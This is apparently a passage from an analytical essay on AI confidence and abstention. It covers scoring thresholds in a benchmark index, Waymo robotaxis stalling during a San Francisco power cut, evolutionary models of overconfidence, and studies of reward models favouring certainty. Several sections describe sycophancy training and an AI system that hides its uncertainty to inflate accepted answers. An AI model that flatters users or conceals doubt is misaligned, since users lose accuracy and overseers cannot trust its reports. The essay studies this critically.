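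Carbon's readiness to decline questions therefore decided first place, even though only a twentieth of the index rewards it directly. In HLE-Diamond, the index's other large knowledge test, each model must state its confidence, but only the correctness of its answer counts.

Abstaining explains much less of the difference between strong and weak models than ability does. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's gains to fewer hallucinations and stronger performance on long, multi-step tasks. Argon scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the version of the index then in use. Cutting a model's hallucination rate from 50% to zero would add only 2.5 points, so most of the improvement must have come from greater ability.

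### The index's hidden threshold

The index discourages guessing among the leading models, even though accuracy has twice the weight of non-hallucination. This is because the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. If a model with Fable 5.1's results (68 right, 22 wrong and 10 unanswered) correctly answered one of those ten questions, its accuracy would rise by one point, which would add 0.10 to its index score. But its hallucination rate would also rise, from 68.8% (22 of 32) to 71.0% (22 of 31), which would subtract 0.11, so the correct answer would lower its score by 0.01.

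In general, if a is the model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, answering one more question raises its index score only when the chance of being right is above

1/[2(1 − a) + (1 − h)].

The threshold is 50% for a model with Argon's results, 58% for Carbon and about 87% for Opus 5.5. For Fable 5.1 it is just above 100%, so even a certain answer doesn't help.

Such a model can gain by declining more questions. Suppose Fable 5.1 could identify ten questions that it had a 30% chance of getting right, and declined them. It would have 65 right answers, 15 wrong and 20 unanswered. Its index score would rise by one point, because it would lose 0.3 points for accuracy and gain 1.3 for non-hallucination. The published gap between Carbon and Opus 5.5 is also one point.

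The net score on AA-Omniscience sets the same confidence threshold for answering every question, 50%, whatever the model's other results. The index combines the same answers in a way that gives each model its own threshold, which a developer has to work out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends stated penalties instead, but the index still gives developers of leading models a reason to reduce guessing.

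### Newer models and wider use of penalties

Carbon's lead lasted about a month. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked Fable 5.2 first, with 65 points on version 5.0.1 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave Neon 61 points, one more than Carbon but fewer than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

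Fable 5.2 can't have overtaken Carbon mainly by guessing less. It led by about five points, and only about half a point of that could have come from avoiding hallucinations, because Carbon already had about 4.5 of the five points available there. Abstaining well can decide the order of nearly equal models, but a clearly more capable model can win without it. Fable 5.2 also cost more to run, at $26.54 per task on the index, against $7.76 for Carbon.

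Google evidently expects customers to care about invented answers. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* advertises the company's lowest fabrication rate yet, though Google measured that rate internally, in its own programming tool. Tom's Hardware also suggests that governments and institutions may treat a low hallucination score as a reason to buy, but neither source gives evidence of actual sales.

More tests now reward models for declining to answer or penalise them for inventing content. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis, which covers models that make routine decisions, includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that isn't part of the Intelligence Index, three language models grade each document. A document that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

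## Driverless taxis that asked for help during a power cut

A driverless taxi that declines to cross a junction can block everyone behind it, whereas a language model that declines a question leaves the user free to look elsewhere. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped in traffic across the city. Some were waiting for a person to confirm that they could cross a junction where the traffic lights had gone dark.

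### How the cars were meant to cross dark signals

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published three days after the outage, adds that a car may still request a "confirmation check" from remote staff. This is escalation, as when a small language model passes a doubtful question to a larger one, except that the helper is a person. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the state's two regulators of driverless taxis, Waymo (2026) says the car waits until a remote agent deals with its request, which usually happens promptly. According to Sims, in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, the agents supply information about the scene while the car's software continues to drive.

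Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars on the road. On the day of the outage, its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

### What happened on the day

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the CPUC's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, which averaged about two per car.

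The count includes cars held up by congestion or by other drivers, so not every stop was at a dark signal. Even if all had been, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four successful crossings. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, just over 60 of them.

Waymo says the first hours went smoothly. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot. According to Lightsource, it announced that it would resume at 7 p.m. on Sunday, about 25 hours after the suspension began. Areas still without power had to wait longer.

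The city's records show trouble well before 5 p.m. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the police, fire and emergency departments, reports that firefighters reaching the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car out of the way. Later, a disabled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a second fire. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It also documented at least four cases of emergency workers moving stalled cars, whereas Waymo knew of two. SFMTA warns that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded, and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

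Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo blamed the wait partly on the same surge in requests from its cars. The overload therefore delayed dispatchers who could have told Waymo which cars to move first. By 5:46 p.m., the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about a car in the path of a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

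CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* offers another explanation, that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. Some of them may have, but that can't explain a surge in requests, because the cars need a working connection to send them.

### How a backlog of reasonable requests grows

A simple queue shows how replies can slow down so suddenly. Suppose that remote staff can answer s requests an hour and that a smaller number, a, arrive. If requests come at random times and some take longer to answer than others, a standard formula gives the average wait before someone picks one up, in hours:

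a/[s(s − a)].

With a capacity of 60 requests an hour, the waits are:

| Requests per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 20 | 30 seconds |
| 50 | 5 minutes |
| 55 | 11 minutes |
| 59 | 59 minutes |
| 120 | No stable average, because the backlog grows by 60 an hour |

If cars send 120 requests an hour and the average answer takes a minute, a car that joins the queue after the first hour has 60 others ahead of it and waits about an hour. This can happen even if every car has a good reason to ask.

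The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to 20 an hour, staff can reduce the queue by only 40 an hour, so they need another 90 minutes to clear the 60 waiting cars. That fits the city's records, in which reports of stalled cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service at 5:55. However, cars returning to the depot also had to cross dark junctions, so new requests probably continued after the suspension. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford CIS, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

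Waymo's request rates aren't public. Waymo told the March hearing that it had about 70 remote agents, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. KQED reports that Waymo employs 70 agents, while CBS News reports that 70 are on duty at any time. If 70 agents had been on duty in December and had helped only the 829 cars in the affected area, each would have been responsible for about 12 cars.

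### Why so many cars needed help at once

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as roadworks in one place and a badly parked truck in another. Suppose that each of 800 cars requests help once every 40 hours on average. That makes an average of 20 requests an hour, and usually between about 11 and 29. The chance of more than 60 in an hour is less than one in a trillion, so staff who can answer 60 seem more than sufficient.

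A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason to request help at the same time. Even if each car now makes only one request every 6 hours and 40 minutes, the total is 120 an hour. The requests are correlated, so if one car needs help with a dark signal, others nearby are much more likely to need it too. Past averages don't reveal this risk, because if one hour in a thousand is like this, the average over all hours is 20.1 requests instead of 20.

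In a smaller outage affecting only 100 of the 800 cars, requests would rise to about 33 an hour, which the staff could still handle. This would explain why, as Waymo reports, the checks had worked well in smaller outages. Expanding the fleet and the staff together doesn't solve the problem. With four times as many of both, staff could answer 240 requests an hour, but a citywide outage would produce 480.

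A power cut can expose a weakness across a whole fleet of taxis without anyone looking for it, whereas KataGo's blind spot mattered only once an opponent searched for it.

### Whether the doubt or the response was at fault

It isn't clear how many of the requests were necessary. Waymo says that its cars can confidently recognise a dark signal in most contexts, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. If agents nearly always approved the crossing, the requests were like the reasoning models' rechecks, which mostly confirmed an earlier result. Waymo gives no figures for how often an agent told a car to wait.

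Even a justified doubt doesn't determine what a car should do. By the earlier rule for escalation, a car should cross without asking only if its chance of doing so safely is above (λ + v)/(1 + λ). Suppose that a safe crossing is worth 1 point and an unsafe one costs 999, which is λ. If asking always leads to a safe crossing in the end, but the wait costs w points, then the value of asking, v, is 1 − w and the threshold is

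1 − w/1,000.

If the penalty for a 30-second wait is 0.1 points, a car should ask unless it is at least 99.99% sure. If the penalty grows in proportion to the wait, a 50-minute wait raises w to 10 points and lowers the threshold to 99%. A car that is 99.5% sure should then ask on an ordinary day but cross during a long backlog, even though its self-assessment is equally good in both cases. A higher penalty for a crash would raise both thresholds, while the risk of blocking an ambulance would lower them.

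To follow this rule, a car would need to know roughly how long a reply will take, which depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing. Waymo's cars obstructed traffic because they stayed in it while waiting for help that was slow to come. They may have been too uncertain about some junctions, but on this evidence the larger fault was how they responded to that uncertainty.

The cars would have disrupted other drivers much less if they had waited at the side of the road. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, argues that they could have pulled over without a connection, and that less human involvement would make them safer. His first point is a good reason to give cars a better fallback. The second is harder to support from this outage, because there are no figures on how the cars would have fared crossing without checking.

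Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the failure was one of operational management and that Waymo should have stopped the service sooner. In the simple queue, a surge from 5 p.m. to 5:55 p.m. leaves 55 cars waiting, and staff need more than 80 minutes to clear them. If Waymo had stopped the service after ten minutes, staff would have needed only 15 minutes. Both figures assume that requests return to normal as soon as the service stops, which is optimistic. At the hearing, Waymo said it did not cancel trips immediately because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations. The power company's estimates of when it would restore electricity had also been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

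Another remedy is to keep more people in reserve. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for compulsory backup staff. In the example, Waymo would have to double its capacity to 120 requests an hour, and five sixths of that capacity would be idle on ordinary days.

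### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main change reduces the number of requests for help. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and lets them cross dark junctions with fewer checks. One decision by Waymo can then settle the same question for hundreds of cars, but if that decision is wrong, they may all make the same mistake.

Waymo also now alerts its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and the training of its hotline staff, but it didn't say how many people it had added or how long its cars had blocked traffic. From July 2026, a state law requires operators of driverless cars to let emergency workers reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. SFMTA wants regulators to also require emergency plans that companies test with the city and update as their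 fleets grow.

Later events show that what helps depends on the kind of emergency. After fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stuck in heavy traffic, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Knowing which areas had no electricity wouldn't have helped. In November, Waymo tracked an approaching storm, reduced its fleet in advance and then paused the service. At least two cars still got into difficulty on flooded streets, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, but the smaller fleet meant fewer cars could get stuck.

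### Tesla and Zoox in the same outage

Mijares Torres (2025) reports in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the outage hadn't affected his company's robotaxis. However, Tesla's service in the area was less automated than Waymo's. Electrek describes it as Level 2 driver assistance, in which a licensed person sits at the wheel, watches the road and takes over when necessary.

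Tesla's cars therefore didn't have to queue for help at a dark junction, but the company needed a driver in the car for every trip. Even if no Tesla stalled, this doesn't show that Tesla's software, without a driver, would have handled the signals better than Waymo's. Musk's claim also doesn't show how many dark signals Tesla's cars came across.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is even harder to compare. The CPUC asked whether other companies had similar stoppages, but neither Waymo's filing nor the city's gives figures for Zoox.

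### Lost service, safety and growth

The suspension lasted 25 hours, about 1% of a quarter, and affected only one of Waymo's regions. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* show that Waymo received 3.9 million trip requests in the last three months of 2025, 40% more than in the previous quarter, and fulfilled 95.5% of them, a slightly higher share than before.

Waymo kept growing in 2026. It had just over 2,500 cars around the time of the outage. *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation, later put the fleet at more than 4,000, with about 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 US cities. In August 2026, the CPUC approved an expansion to Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

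Waymo also told the March hearing that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. This is the company's own figure, and a crash rate doesn't include the harm done when a stationary car delays an ambulance. Neither the safety record nor the growth can be credited to the confirmation checks, because there is no comparable fleet that drove without them. The growth also doesn't show that the outage did not harm Waymo's business, since the company might otherwise have grown faster.

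Stalled cars may hurt Waymo's standing with public authorities more than with passengers. According to GSMinfo, the mayor's administration now thinks robotaxis work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones, and it uses digital boundaries to keep them away from large events. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to construction zones, not the outage.

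A driverless car's mistake can harm its company far more than losing a day's service. In 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and Cyprus Mail reports that this eventually led the company to stop operating.

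## When rivals and users respond to displayed confidence

Good's theorem, the general argument that self-knowledge can't hurt, assumes that nobody reacts to what the decision-maker learns about itself. But rivals and customers often react. A rival may push harder against an opponent that seems unsure, and a customer may prefer the assistant that sounds certain. Biologists and economists have studied such reactions mainly to explain why people are overconfident, and some argue that overestimating one's strength can work better than judging it accurately.

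### A contest that overconfidence wins

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler 2009; published in *Nature* in 2011) describes a game in which two contestants can each claim a prize worth r. If only one claims it, that contestant gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the prize. If neither claims it, both get nothing. Each contestant claims the prize whenever it believes it is the stronger one.

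If contestants judged strength perfectly, the weaker one would always stay out and nobody would fight, so Johnson and Fowler assume that they misjudge each other. In the simplest version of their model, each contestant is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate its rival's strength by a fixed amount, here called one point. Contestants can also overrate their own strength (overconfidence) or underrate it (underconfidence). They can't see each other's confidence, so overconfidence can't help a contestant in this model by scaring off rivals.

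A contestant that is overconfident by one point, an unbiased one, and one that is underconfident by one point behave differently only in close calls, where the rival looks less than one point stronger or weaker. In these contests, the overconfident contestant always claims the prize, the unbiased one claims it only when the rival looks weaker, and the underconfident one never claims it. A contestant in a close call is really the stronger of the two if it has overrated its rival, and the weaker if it has underrated its rival. Over all close calls, these two cases are equally common.

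Suppose that everyone else is overconfident by one point. When our contestant is really the stronger, its rival claims the prize half the time, so a claim is worth r − c/2 on average. When it is really the weaker, its rival always claims, so it loses the fight and pays c. The average value of claiming in a close call is therefore

½(r − c/2) − ½c = r/2 − 3c/4,

which is above zero when r/c is greater than 3/2.

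With a prize of 4 and a fighting cost of 1, each claim in a close call earns 1.25 on average. Over 100 close calls, the overconfident contestant earns 125 and the underconfident one earns nothing. The unbiased one claims about half the time, so it earns about half as much as the overconfident one. If the prize is only 1, each claim loses 0.25 on average, so the overconfident contestant loses 25 and would have done better to stay out.

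The value of claiming also depends on how bold the others are. If everyone else stays out of close calls, a claim is worth 3r/4 − c/4, which is above zero once r/c exceeds 1/3. With c set at 1, the average values are:

| Prize | Everyone else claims in close calls | Everyone else stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.25 | +2.75 |
| 1 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.65 | −0.10 |

In Johnson and Fowler's model, more successful types spread through a population, either by having more offspring or because others copy them. Overconfidence takes over when the prize is worth more than 1.5 times the cost of a fight, and underconfidence can take over when it is worth less than a third of the cost. Between those values, the two can coexist. If the prize equals the cost, for example, both types do equally well when two thirds of the population is overconfident. An unbiased population can also survive in this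 middle range, but only if contestants make small enough errors in judging each other.

A contestant does best when its overconfidence is limited. If it overrates itself by more than one point, it claims prizes even when it is certain to be weaker than its rival, and it is harmed in fights it can't win. For the same reason, somewhat overconfident contestants beat those that always claim the prize.

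Errors of varying size are more realistic, and they let overconfidence win at lower values of r/c. When Johnson and Fowler drew the errors from a bell curve, overconfidence won once r/c was above about 0.7, and this threshold stayed about the same with three contestants. If a fight harmed the winner only a fifth as much as the loser, the threshold fell to about 0.45. An entirely unbiased population was stable only at a single value of r/c. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) also found that overconfident states came to predominate in a simulation of war.

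### Bold action without a false belief

The unbiased contestant judges its own strength accurately but has to follow a poor rule. It claims only when it thinks it is stronger than its rival, whatever the prize is worth. If the rival is certain to claim, a contestant should fight for a prize of 4 at a cost of 1 whenever its chance of winning is above 25%, but under this rule it stays out unless it thinks its chance is above 50%. Overconfidence partly corrects for the rule by making the contestant claim more often.

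In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) criticise explanations of overconfidence that rely on its benefits in conflicts. They argue that these explanations must distinguish bias in an individual's beliefs from bias in the outcomes of its decisions. In Johnson and Fowler's game, the profit comes from claiming when contestants are closely matched. A contestant that correctly puts its chance of winning a fight at 50% can work out that claiming is worth 1.25 on average, and so claim as often as an overconfident one.

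The accurate contestant does better if the stakes vary. Suppose half of the close calls are over a prize of 4, half are over a prize of 1, and everyone else always claims. The overconfident contestant earns 1.25 when the prize is 4 and loses 0.25 when it is 1, an average of 0.50. The accurate one claims only the larger prizes and averages 0.625.

Johnson and Fowler accept part of this argument. They show that their overconfident contestants behave as if they calculated a claim's expected payoff and compared it with the smallest payoff that would justify the risk. They regard overconfidence as a shortcut that reaches the same decisions with much less thought.

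*The evolution of error*, a later article by Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), gives several reasons why evolution might have favoured the shortcut. A biased belief may take a brain fewer resources to produce than a calculation, or be faster to act on. It may also have been easier to evolve from abilities that animals already had. And natural selection can stop at a fairly good solution if every small step towards a better one makes the animal worse off.

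The last two reasons don't apply to a system that engineers design. Johnson and colleagues use the example of a smoke alarm, which manufacturers make very sensitive because a false alarm over burnt toast does far less harm than a missed fire. The manufacturer only needs to set a low threshold, not make the alarm overestimate the amount of smoke. The developer of a bidding program can likewise keep the program's estimate of its chances accurate and lower the minimum chance at which it bids.

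Cost and speed could still matter for an AI system, because estimating its chances may take extra computation. It may also ignore a stated penalty for errors, as most of the language models described earlier did. Such a model follows one rule at all stakes, like the contestants in the game, and a bias in its confidence might happen to improve its results. But a threshold set outside the model to match the stakes would give the same improvement, and would continue to do so when the stakes changed.

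Whether overconfidence or underconfidence wins also depends on the contest. *Overconfidence is universal*, a study of four populations, points out that Johnson and Fowler's model can produce either, and that Johnson and Fowler only speculated that prizes in human history were usually large enough to favour overconfidence. A company can't assume that the prizes in its own market are large enough.

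### When an opponent can see the doubt

An accurate contestant can match an overconfident one in this game because its beliefs are private. People find it harder to hide what they believe. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, because a person who knows the truth may give it away. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) adds that sincere belief spares people the mental effort of lying and can reduce the punishment if others discover the falsehood. Self-deception also lets people show more confidence than they should, which has social advantages.

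In this game, a claim is worth less when the rival can see the contestant's doubt. Suppose the accurate contestant still claims in every close call, but its rival can see that it is unsure and always claims too. The accurate contestant now has to fight even when it is stronger, so the average value of a claim falls from r/2 − 3c/4 to r/2 − c. With a prize of 4 and a cost of 1, the value falls from 1.25 to 1. With a prize of 1.8 and the same cost, it falls from 0.15 to −0.10, and the contestant should stop claiming. A rule of claiming in every close call is therefore not always enough to replace actual confidence.

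If the contestant could instead bluff its rival into staying out every time, it would collect the whole prize, even when it was the weaker of the two. Bluffing doesn't require overconfidence. *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) models the two separately. In that model, bluffing brings a clear but risky advantage, while overconfidence can harm the contestant that has it.

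Experiments with people support the idea that a bluff is more convincing when the bluffer believes it. *Deception and self-deception* reports two experiments in which a total of 688 people did a difficult mental task. The researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Those participants became more overconfident, even in the private estimates they gave before those conversations. Participants whose confidence the researchers raised with imprecise feedback also became more persuasive.

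Confidence seems to help people impress others more than it helps them perform. Scientific American describes a two-year study of almost 1,000 Australian high school boys, in which overconfidence about athletic ability predicted greater popularity but not better athletic performance. *Self-confidence, Overconfidence and Prenatal Testosterone Exposure* reports a laboratory study in which participants set expectations for their own performance and had nobody to impress. The overconfident ones earned eight or nine pounds less on average than the others because they aimed too high.

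An AI system doesn't blush or hesitate as a nervous negotiator might, so its developer has more control over what an opponent can see. A bargaining program can calculate that its position is weak and still write a firm offer in its usual style. But its uncertainty can show in other ways. The program may take longer to reply when its confidence is low, pass difficult offers to a person, or include its reasoning in a message. If the developer has published the program's weights, an opponent can run a copy and measure its confidence directly, much as KataGo's attacker ran KataGo's network to predict its moves.

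A developer can protect such a system in three ways without making it overconfident. The developer can keep the estimate out of everything the opponent receives. It can make the system's visible behaviour the same whether the estimate is high or low, for example by fixing the reply time. Or it can have the system commit to a rule in advance, so that an opponent who sees its doubt has no reason to expect it to back down. Each of these can have drawbacks. A fixed reply time, for example, slows down easy decisions.

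### Why confident claims persuade people at all

The University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident* gives an explanation by the economists Chris Dawson and David de Meza of why listeners still pay attention to confidence, even if most people exaggerate their ability. They compare overconfidence to a peacock's tail, a burden that only a healthy bird can carry. Overconfident people take on things they can't do and suffer for it, but capable people suffer less. Great confidence therefore remains a sign of ability, even though listeners discount it.

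Dawson and de Meza argue that listeners who discount stated confidence will underestimate people who aren't overconfident. Suppose listeners assume that everyone adds 20 percentage points to their true chance of success. They will read an honest 80% as 60%, and if they only act on 75% or more, they will ignore advice they should have taken. They will still act on the advice of an overconfident adviser who claims 99%, because they read it as 79%. Dawson and de Meza also suggest that people limit the damage by fearing losses, which lets them talk boldly while acting cautiously.

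The explanation doesn't fit language models well. A peacock bears the burden of its own tail, but a model uses about as many tokens to state an invented fact with certainty as to state a real one, and the user suffers from the error. Unless someone penalises confident mistakes, a weak model can sound certain as easily as a strong one, so its tone is no evidence of ability. Readers who have learned from other people that confidence goes with competence may still treat it as evidence.

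### Users and reward models that prefer certainty

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

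The same experiments suggest that the problem lies partly in the wording of the models' default explanations, which left out useful information about how reliable the answers were. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Training may discourage models from telling users when they are unsure. Companies commonly ask people to choose between two answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and use its scores in reinforcement learning. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) examined data of this kind and found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. It also found that the models of the time rarely expressed doubt unprompted, and that when researchers asked them to state their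 confidence, about 47% of their confident answers were wrong on average. Those models are now old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but companies still train models on people's preferences.

A reward model can learn the same bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al., 2024) found that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers stated with high confidence, whatever their quality. Training on those scores rewards a model for stating high confidence even if it could produce a better estimate. The RLCR training described earlier instead penalizes confident wrong answers.

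Preferring certainty can leave users worse off. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment from 2024, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a mock AI search engine. When the engine used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, but got more of the questions right. A company that measured only trust would have counted such phrases as a failure, even though they improved users' accuracy.

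### Training a model to agree with mistakes

A model trained for approval might lose its self-knowledge as well as its willingness to express doubt. Sahoo tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper from April 2026. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In training, Qwen3-8B earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer and 0.2 for hedging, and lost 1 point for contradicting that answer. It could earn up to 0.5 more for using words that express certainty.

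Sahoo then tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in five subjects, along with the original model and a version trained on correct answers to trivia questions:

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| Trained on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.042 |

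Training for agreement raised the calibration error by only 0.006. If the training had no effect, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 38% of the time. The paper's title refers to a collapse, but Sahoo uses the word to describe where the trend might lead and acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant.

The last column comes from correcting each model's probabilities with 200 of the questions and testing the correction on the other 800. Sahoo stresses that the agreeable model still had a higher error than the model trained on correct answers. But the gap is again small, and the agreeable model did better than the original model. These results don't show that the training did lasting damage to the model's calibration.

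The results don't show that such training is harmless either. Sahoo tested one 8-billion-parameter model after 750 training steps, and it resisted the training somewhat. Before training, the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. Longer training or a stronger reward might have had a larger effect.

The test also measured something different from what the reward encouraged. Sahoo calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the four answer options, but the reward for certainty applied to the words the model wrote. A model could learn to write "definitely" more often while those probabilities hardly changed, and this test wouldn't detect it. The result is consistent with the model still having roughly the same information about its own accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the model's written answers would convey that information to a user.

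### Holding a doubt and showing it

A system's self-assessment can improve its work even if users never see it. A model can use its confidence to choose between drafts, or to decide whether to look up a document or call a larger model, and then answer without stating that confidence. Users' reactions to expressed uncertainty therefore give the developer at most a reason to hide the estimate, not to remove it.

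Whether an AI system can acceptably hide a weakness it has detected depends on who it is hiding it from, even if it displays the same confidence in each case. A poker program that conceals a weak hand from its opponent is playing properly, and its owner benefits. A medical assistant that conceals a doubt from a patient is withholding something the patient needs to decide whether to see a doctor.

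A system that hides its uncertainty can look better to its developer while helping its users less. Suppose it answers the 100 tasks from the start, 60 with a 90% chance of success and 40 with a 20% chance, for a user who gains 1 point by relying on a right answer and loses 1 by relying on a wrong one. If the system states its confidence, the user relies on only the 60 strong answers and scores 48 on average. If it sounds equally certain every time, the user relies on all 100 and scores 24 on average. A developer who counts accepted answers will see a rise from 60 to 100, although the user's score has halved.

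A user can recover some of the loss by checking answers. If each check subtracts 0.2 points and always catches a wrong answer, a user who can't tell strong answers from weak ones does best by checking all 100. That yields 62 points for the right answers minus 20 for the checks, or 42. This is still 6 points less than the user would get with the system's own estimates, and the checks replace information the system already had.

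Adding the same warning to every answer may protect the company from complaints, but the user still has to either rely on all the answers or check them all.

Users may trust a confident system less once they have seen it fail. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala and colleagues had people bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. Even a few answers with misleading confidence damaged people's trust and their betting results, and trust recovered very slowly. This suggests that overconfidence can later lose a company customers. But neither this study nor the one by Kim and colleagues gave people a choice between a confident system and a calibrated one, so the results don't show that users would switch.

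How much a company loses by showing doubt therefore depends on how soon users discover errors. A programmer whose code fails to run finds out within minutes, but someone who takes bad advice about a pension may not find out for decades. Suppose that a bold assistant attracts 60 of every 100 new customers and a calibrated one attracts 40. If the bold assistant loses 10% of its customers each month because of confident mistakes, and the calibrated one loses 5%, the calibrated one has more of those original customers left after eight months. If customers never notice the mistakes and both assistants lose 5% a month, the calibrated one never catches up.

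A company with a calibrated system can shorten that delay by publishing its record, such as how often answers given at 80% confidence turned out to be right. Customers who trust the record have no reason to treat a stated 80% as 60%. An overconfident rival could copy the wording, but independent tests would show that its answers were right less often than it claimed.
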